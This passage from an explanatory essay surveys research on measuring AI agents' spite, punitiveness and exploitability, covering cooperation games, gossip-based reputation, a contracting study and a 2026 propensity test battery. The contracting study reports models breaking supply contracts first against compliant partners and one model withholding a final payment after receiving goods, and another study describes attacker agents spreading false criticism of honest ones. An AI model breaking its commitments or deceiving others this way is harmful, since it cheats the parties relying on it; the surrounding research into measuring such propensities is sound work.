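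Neither measure requires costly punishment, because an agent can often protect itself just by withdrawing. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small Qwen model learned to cooperate with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperated, but to defect against one that always defected. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents gossiped about one another and gradually stopped cooperating with a member that always defected. Most models also did better than two attackers that praised each other and spread false criticism of honest agents.

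Withdrawal works less well in a public goods game because it hurts the whole group, so an agent there may need a way to fine or exclude a free rider.

An agent that resists exploitation may still exploit others. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise their own payoff while carrying out supply contracts over 11 simulated weeks. When the other side broke the contract first, the models stopped complying in 89.5 to 100 percent of games. They also broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games in which the other side would have complied. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Telling the models not to defect first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, greatly reduced these first breaches.

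Reducing spite may have a subtler drawback. If others know that an agent isn't spiteful, they may fear it less and offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues consider this effect but expect it to be small, partly because other agents may not know the agent's preferences. That reason would weaken if developers published spite test results. Taylor raises the opposite concern, that training a model to resist exploitation might make it more punitive, and leaves the question to experiments. Measuring the drop in cooperation and the severity of punishment before and after such training would help answer it.

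### What the 2026 battery adds

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a general test. Its questions cover 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism and psychopathy, but not spite, vengefulness or punitiveness. The paper defines competitiveness as preferring relative advantage. Measuring that is no substitute for measuring spite, because an agent can want to win without valuing the other's loss for its own sake.

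Each of the 8,376 questions has three options. One serves the stated goal, one expresses the propensity, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. A model that often picks the unrelated mistake is probably careless, and most punishment games have no way to check for this.

The scale runs from −3 to +3, with 0 for an agent that only pursues its goal. On the cooperativeness scale, one question near the top is whether to give another company trade secrets when doing so would bankrupt one's own, so the upper half of that scale comes close to measuring how exploitable an agent is.

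Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate the propensities of any AI system. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.1 then judged which levels of a propensity would lead to the right answer. Its judgement matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. The two models therefore agreed moderately about the questions, but this does not show that the answers predict behaviour. Romero and colleagues say that future work should study agents over several turns.

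Multiple-choice questions could measure punitiveness on a scale. Zero could stand for the smallest fine that deters free riding, positive scores for harsher fines, and negative scores for increasing unwillingness to punish. Ann's five points would be near zero and ten points well above it. Separate questions could make the target a cooperator, so that any fine counted against the agent. But multiple-choice questions can't show how an agent behaves after several rounds of retaliation, so measuring how harshly it retaliates and whether it stops would still require repeated games.
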